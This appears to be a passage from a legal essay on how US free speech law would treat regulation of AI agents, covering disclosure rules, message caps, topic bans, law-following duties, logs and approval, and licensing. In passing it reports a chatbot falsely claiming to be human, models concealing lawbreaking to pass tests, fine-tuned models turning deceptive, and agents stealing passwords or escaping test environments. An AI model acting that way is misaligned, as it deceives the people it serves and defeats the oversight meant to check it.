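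The company that sells the agent would usually be the one to challenge a rule, because it has the most money at stake and a court may let it assert its users' rights. Users could also sue. The result would depend partly on whose right the court thought the rule burdened, but often more on how the rule was worded.

### Saying that an agent is software

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

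The tenant's email to the councillor wouldn't break this law, because she didn't mean to mislead anyone and the email had nothing to do with a sale or an election. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or nearly all automated (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 410*, 2025), and most of the messages from her account are presumably her own.

The committee was analysing a bill that would have covered the email. It would have required any bot that communicates autonomously to disclose in its first message that it is a bot, and to answer truthfully if asked. The committee quoted a WIRED reporter who had asked a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, and got the reply "I'm the real deal, baby!" Microsoft supported the bill and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but it stalled in committee in August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill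 No. 410*, 2025).

California enacted a narrower rule in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it bars companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from passing off a customer service chatbot as human, and generally requires them to let customers reach a human employee. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

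American courts are usually suspicious of laws that compel speech, but they are more lenient when a law requires factual disclosures in advertising. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The state disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under the ruling, a state may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

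The Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. This disclosure was true and relevant, but the Court thought the requirement too burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

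A state could very probably require the tenant's agent to say that an AI agent sent the message when it hires the repairer, because that statement is short and factual. Barthold would apply the lenient test only to commercial transactions and to disclosures that prevent deception, and he doubts that even children think chatbots are human. That doubt is reasonable when someone has opened a chatbot herself, but less so when a councillor receives an email from the tenant's own account and has no way of knowing that software wrote it.

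But that email isn't commercial, and political writers have a right to stay anonymous. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her, partly because people may fear retaliation and partly because an author may decide what to leave out of her own leaflet.

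A label saying that software sent a message reveals much less than McIntyre's name would have, since millions of people use agents. It could still make the councillor take the tenant less seriously. If the tenant read and approved the email, she has a good objection to a law that makes her disclose how she wrote it. Her objection is weak if she never saw the email, because the label then corrects the false impression that she did. The Assembly bill covered only autonomous communication, which seems about the right scope. But officials might need an agent's log to find out whether its user had approved a message, and the log would identify an anonymous writer.

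Disclosure rules are more vulnerable when they contain advice. California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, requires operators to remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Barthold objects that the advice to take a break is the government's opinion. Courts may well agree. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A year later, NetChoice challenged New York's required warnings on similar grounds. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces.

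### Limiting how many messages agents send

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used software to submit more than 7.7 million of them under invented names.

A state can punish people for submitting comments under false names without limiting how many genuine comments an agent may send. A cap on volume mainly affects genuine messages, such as those from a tenants' union whose agent emails a councillor whenever a member has no heating.

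Federal law already restricts automated calls and texts that people haven't agreed to receive. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission applied it to calls that use AI-generated voices, after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. Political consultants had earlier challenged the part of the law that covers mobile phones, because it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was content-based and unconstitutional. But it struck down only the exemption, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

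This suggests that a neutral limit on automation can apply even to political messages, but unwanted emails are less intrusive than unwanted phone calls, and an official can filter them. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state must also seriously consider narrower remedies. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics, because the state hadn't shown that it had seriously tried other measures, such as orders against particular people who blocked the doors. A state that let each agent send only 20 emails a day to officials would have to explain why spam filters weren't enough, while a cap of several thousand would be much easier to defend.

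If the cap applied only to emails about elections or housing, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The union could then cite *Meyer v. Grant*, in which Colorado's ban on paid petition circulators had reduced a campaign's audience.

A government office has more freedom to manage its own inbox. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to make officials listen to them. An agency could therefore group identical comments or accept only one from each person, as long as it didn't favour one side. Federal agencies must respond to significant points the public raises, but they don't have to count comments like votes, so a person loses little if an agency reads a repeated argument only once.

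### Keeping agents off certain subjects

Suppose the tenant asks her agent whether she may stop paying rent until the heating works. A New York bill, S7263, would bar AI systems from giving a "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounts to practising law, medicine or several other professions without a licence. Barthold argues that the bill would fail strict scrutiny because it would also cover explanations of statutes and lists of treatment options, and that it would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

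If the First Amendment covers the agent's answer, New York's bill would probably fail as written. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category, and its decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*, about talk therapy, made this kind of law harder to defend. Supporters of the bill could reply that states have long stopped unqualified people from practising law, and that answering a question about the tenant's own lease is closer to legal practice than publishing a book about leases. A state could more safely adopt one of Barthold's narrower suggestions, such as forbidding AI systems to claim to be licensed or to tell people they needn't see a doctor.

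Whatever the agent may tell her about the law, a state could still make it get her confirmation before it cancelled a rent payment.

Even full protection doesn't rule out every ban on speech about a subject. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups "material support", even when the support consisted of teaching them to settle disputes peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a restriction on instructions for making biological weapons could survive strict scrutiny for the same reason. That seems right if the restriction covers usable instructions and leaves people free to discuss biology. Barthold thinks strict scrutiny might also allow a rule requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, but not one requiring them to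 end the conversation.

Some bills would instead limit who may use AI systems. New York's S 5668 would make every user prove their age before chatting, according to FIRE, and would fine providers for "misleading" replies that cause harm. The proposed federal GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots, so providers would have to check adults' ages as well.

States will rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Age checks burden adults, who have a right to see most of this material, and the Court had applied strict scrutiny to earlier laws of this type. It applied only intermediate scrutiny to the Texas law. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep minors from material they have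 no right to see includes the power to require age checks by ordinary means.

The ruling doesn't obviously extend to agents, because minors do have a right to most of what an agent tells them. Lower courts have reached different results in cases about other services. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked a Texas law requiring age checks for downloading apps, concluding that it was content-based and probably unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis had warned that courts wouldn't confine *Paxton* to pornography.

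Age checks might be less of a burden for an agent's user than for a website's visitor, because someone who has connected a bank card and an email account to her agent has already told the company who she is. The burden is heavier for a person who only wants to ask an embarrassing medical question.

### Making agents refuse illegal acts

A legislature could also regulate what agents do without changing who counts as a legal subject. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws, even if their users tell them to. The proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them the rights of legal persons.

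O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments using AI agents. An official can refuse an illegal order, and may fear prosecution if he obeys it. Software has no such fear, and immunity rules often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits afterwards. The researchers would therefore test agents for obedience to law before letting government departments use them in sensitive roles. They are less sure about private agents, because a strict approval system could restrict people's liberty. They consider milder rules for those agents, such as making developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow.

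A duty to refuse illegal *acts* should rarely raise a free speech problem. The tenant may not break into the boiler manufacturer's computers, so neither she nor the developer loses a right when her agent refuses to do it. Agency law supports this, since a human agent doesn't have to follow an unlawful instruction.

The duty poses a greater risk to speech when the law restricts what can be said. O'Keefe and colleagues list one version that would make anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable if the agent isn't law-following. If this covered defamation, a careful developer might stop its agents from criticising anyone by name. The tenant could then lose an accurate review as well as the false one, much as readers in *Smith v. California* would have lost access to lawful books. Another version on their list, a duty to take reasonable care, would suppress much less lawful speech.

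An agent would also have to decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it might predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribing the judge. They warn that a single trial judge could then change how every such agent behaves. The danger is considerable for speech, because a mistaken ruling on defamation now mostly affects the parties until an appeals court corrects it, but agents that followed it could start refusing millions of people's messages within hours. It would be better for agents to wait for an appeals court before refusing speech that looks lawful, and to be stricter about things like theft.

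O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest remedies that don't involve punishment. For example, if a lawless agent tricked the repairer into a bad deal, he could cancel the contract. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate of good behaviour. Neither remedy depends on which opinions an agent expresses.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks to Spanish law for existing models of such duties without personhood. It also examines the plan's technical constraints, which are probably the harder part. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that capable systems may conceal their lawbreaking, so an agent could pass the test and break the law later.

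### Keeping records and asking a person first

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs and human oversight for the systems it classifies as high-risk. An American state could similarly require agents to record their actions and ask a person before taking risky steps.

The First Amendment has little bearing on a rule that requires users to approve risky steps by their agents, such as payments or logins. Requiring approval for messages is different, because the delay could matter to a union that wants to reach every councillor before a vote. A rule that covered all messages to strangers would still be content-neutral, and it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if the state could show that agents often send messages their users don't want.

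A narrower rule might be harder to defend. A state could require approval only when an agent is about to accuse someone of a crime, which would have stopped the forgery accusation and delayed very little else. But that rule would depend on what the agent wrote, so a court might treat it as content-based. The state could avoid this problem by leaving the matter to ordinary negligence law, under which a jury could decide that a careful company would have built in the same check.

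Approval rules would also strengthen users' free speech claims, because the state would find it harder to restrict an email for other reasons once the user had read and approved it.

A state could probably make companies keep agents' logs, but probably could not make them hand over every user's log in case one proved useful. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the records to police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before handing the records over, but it left the record-keeping requirement in place. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors, because the state collected the names from nearly every charity and seldom used them to investigate fraud.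 A log of what the tenant reads and whom she writes to reveals much more than a donation does.

### Licensing agents before release

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems without taking part in a federal testing programme. Mark and Scher recommend something similar and compare it to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft designs.

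Unlike aircraft, agents can write emails to councillors, and courts have long distrusted laws that make people get permission before they speak. Under such laws, a censor can suppress a work before anyone has seen it, without having to persuade a court that it is unlawful. Maryland once required a state board to approve every film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the board could hold up a film for a long time and the exhibitor had to go to court to challenge a refusal.

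Mark and Scher draw four requirements from *Freedman* and later cases. Licensing standards must be clear, officials must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. A licensing law that has nothing to do with content needs fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for park events of more than 50 people without requiring the procedures it had demanded for films in *Freedman*.

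The developer would be the obvious challenger, and would argue that a safety test for a language model tests what the model writes. Mark and Scher concede that this is partly true, and that training a model to pass a test can unintentionally change its other answers. In one experiment, after researchers trained models to write insecure code, some of the models gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations.

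This objection would be strong if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's politics. It is weaker if they test whether an agent steals passwords or escapes from its test environment, since those are actions. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in *Vartuli*. It allowed a registration rule for an automatic trading system but wouldn't apply the rule to the same program as a source of commentary. A licence for agents that move money would therefore be easier to defend than one for anything that answers questions.

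The law could still be struck down for giving officials too much discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a rule under which a mayor could refuse permits for newspaper racks on almost any ground. A law that let officials reject agents "contrary to the public interest" would have the same fault, even if officials never used that power against anyone for their politics.

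### Where the choice of view matters

The table shows how each rule would likely fare under each view. Agency law isn't a theory of free speech, so its column shows the likely result if courts attribute the agent's acts to a person or company and then consider that party's rights.

| Rule | The listener has a right | The user speaks | The developer speaks or carries speech | No protection unless a person means it | Agency law attributes the act |
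|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must identify themselves as AI | Survives, since it informs readers | Survives in sales; doubtful for political messages she approved | Survives if short and factual | Survives, except perhaps for messages a person approved | Survives; resembles an agent's reason to disclose a principal |
| Caps on messages | Survives if people can still get what they ask for | A high, neutral cap survives; a low one may fail | A neutral cap probably survives | Survives | Survives, subject to the user's right in messages she authorised |
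| Bans on topics or advice | Usually fails; a narrow ban on weapons instructions may survive | Fails for messages she chose to send; unclear for advice she receives | Usually fails | Often survives, but a ban on one viewpoint may fail | Depends on the rights of the person behind the agent |
| Duty to refuse illegal acts | Survives for acts; strict liability for words may fail | Same | Same | Survives | Survives |
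| Logs and human approval | Survives; routine state access to reading records may fail | Survives for payments; approval for messages probably survives | Survives as product design | Survives, though privacy law still limits access to logs | Survives; fits the rules on authority |
| Licensing before release | Needs safeguards if it covers information | Needs safeguards if it blocks a means of speaking | Needs safeguards; the developer has the best case | Survives | Survives, unless it burdens someone's own speech |

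The choice of view matters most for topic bans and licensing. It makes almost no difference to payment limits or a duty not to break into computers, because no one has a free speech right to make payments or break into computers in person. On caps and disclosure, supporters of different views could often agree if the legislature set a high cap or required only a short disclosure statement.

Salib's view would leave states less freedom than the column on meaning suggests, because a ban on using agents to write to officials would still have to pass intermediate scrutiny.

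### Two ways to get it wrong

If courts protect agents' output broadly, companies could use their users' rights to fight rules that protect those users. xAI has already invoked its users' rights to challenge Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Crawford predicts "slopigation", an endless series of lawsuits defending content that no human expressed, and fears that these lawsuits could eliminate many kinds of AI regulation.

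Even when courts eventually reject a company's bad claim, the company can gain a good deal from the delay. Minnesota's law is on hold during xAI's appeal, and a safety rule that spends two years on hold may be obsolete when it takes effect. Courts therefore have a reason to decide early which parts of a rule affect speech and to let the rest operate while the case continues.

If protection is weak, a government could control what people learn and say through their agents. Mark and Scher give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. Barthold imagines an American model that declines to help with a petition or quietly redirects its argument. A Minnesota bill, SF 4114, would exclude AI from the free speech clause of the state's constitution. The bill couldn't affect the First Amendment, as Barthold points out,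 but it shows that some legislators would like more of this power.

The second danger is worse for agents than for books. People usually know that a banned book exists, but if a state requires agents to leave certain facts out of their summaries, the tenant may never learn that anything is missing and so not sue. The developer would know, because it would have to make the change. That is a strong reason to let developers assert their users' rights, even though some will do so mainly to protect their profits.

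Even if courts or legislatures protected agents' output from the state, some of the danger would remain. A developer could still keep its agent from handling political topics for commercial reasons, and a website such as Amazon could still set its own terms, because the First Amendment doesn't bind them. If a few companies supply most people's agents, their rules could restrict what the tenant reads and sends as much as a statute would.
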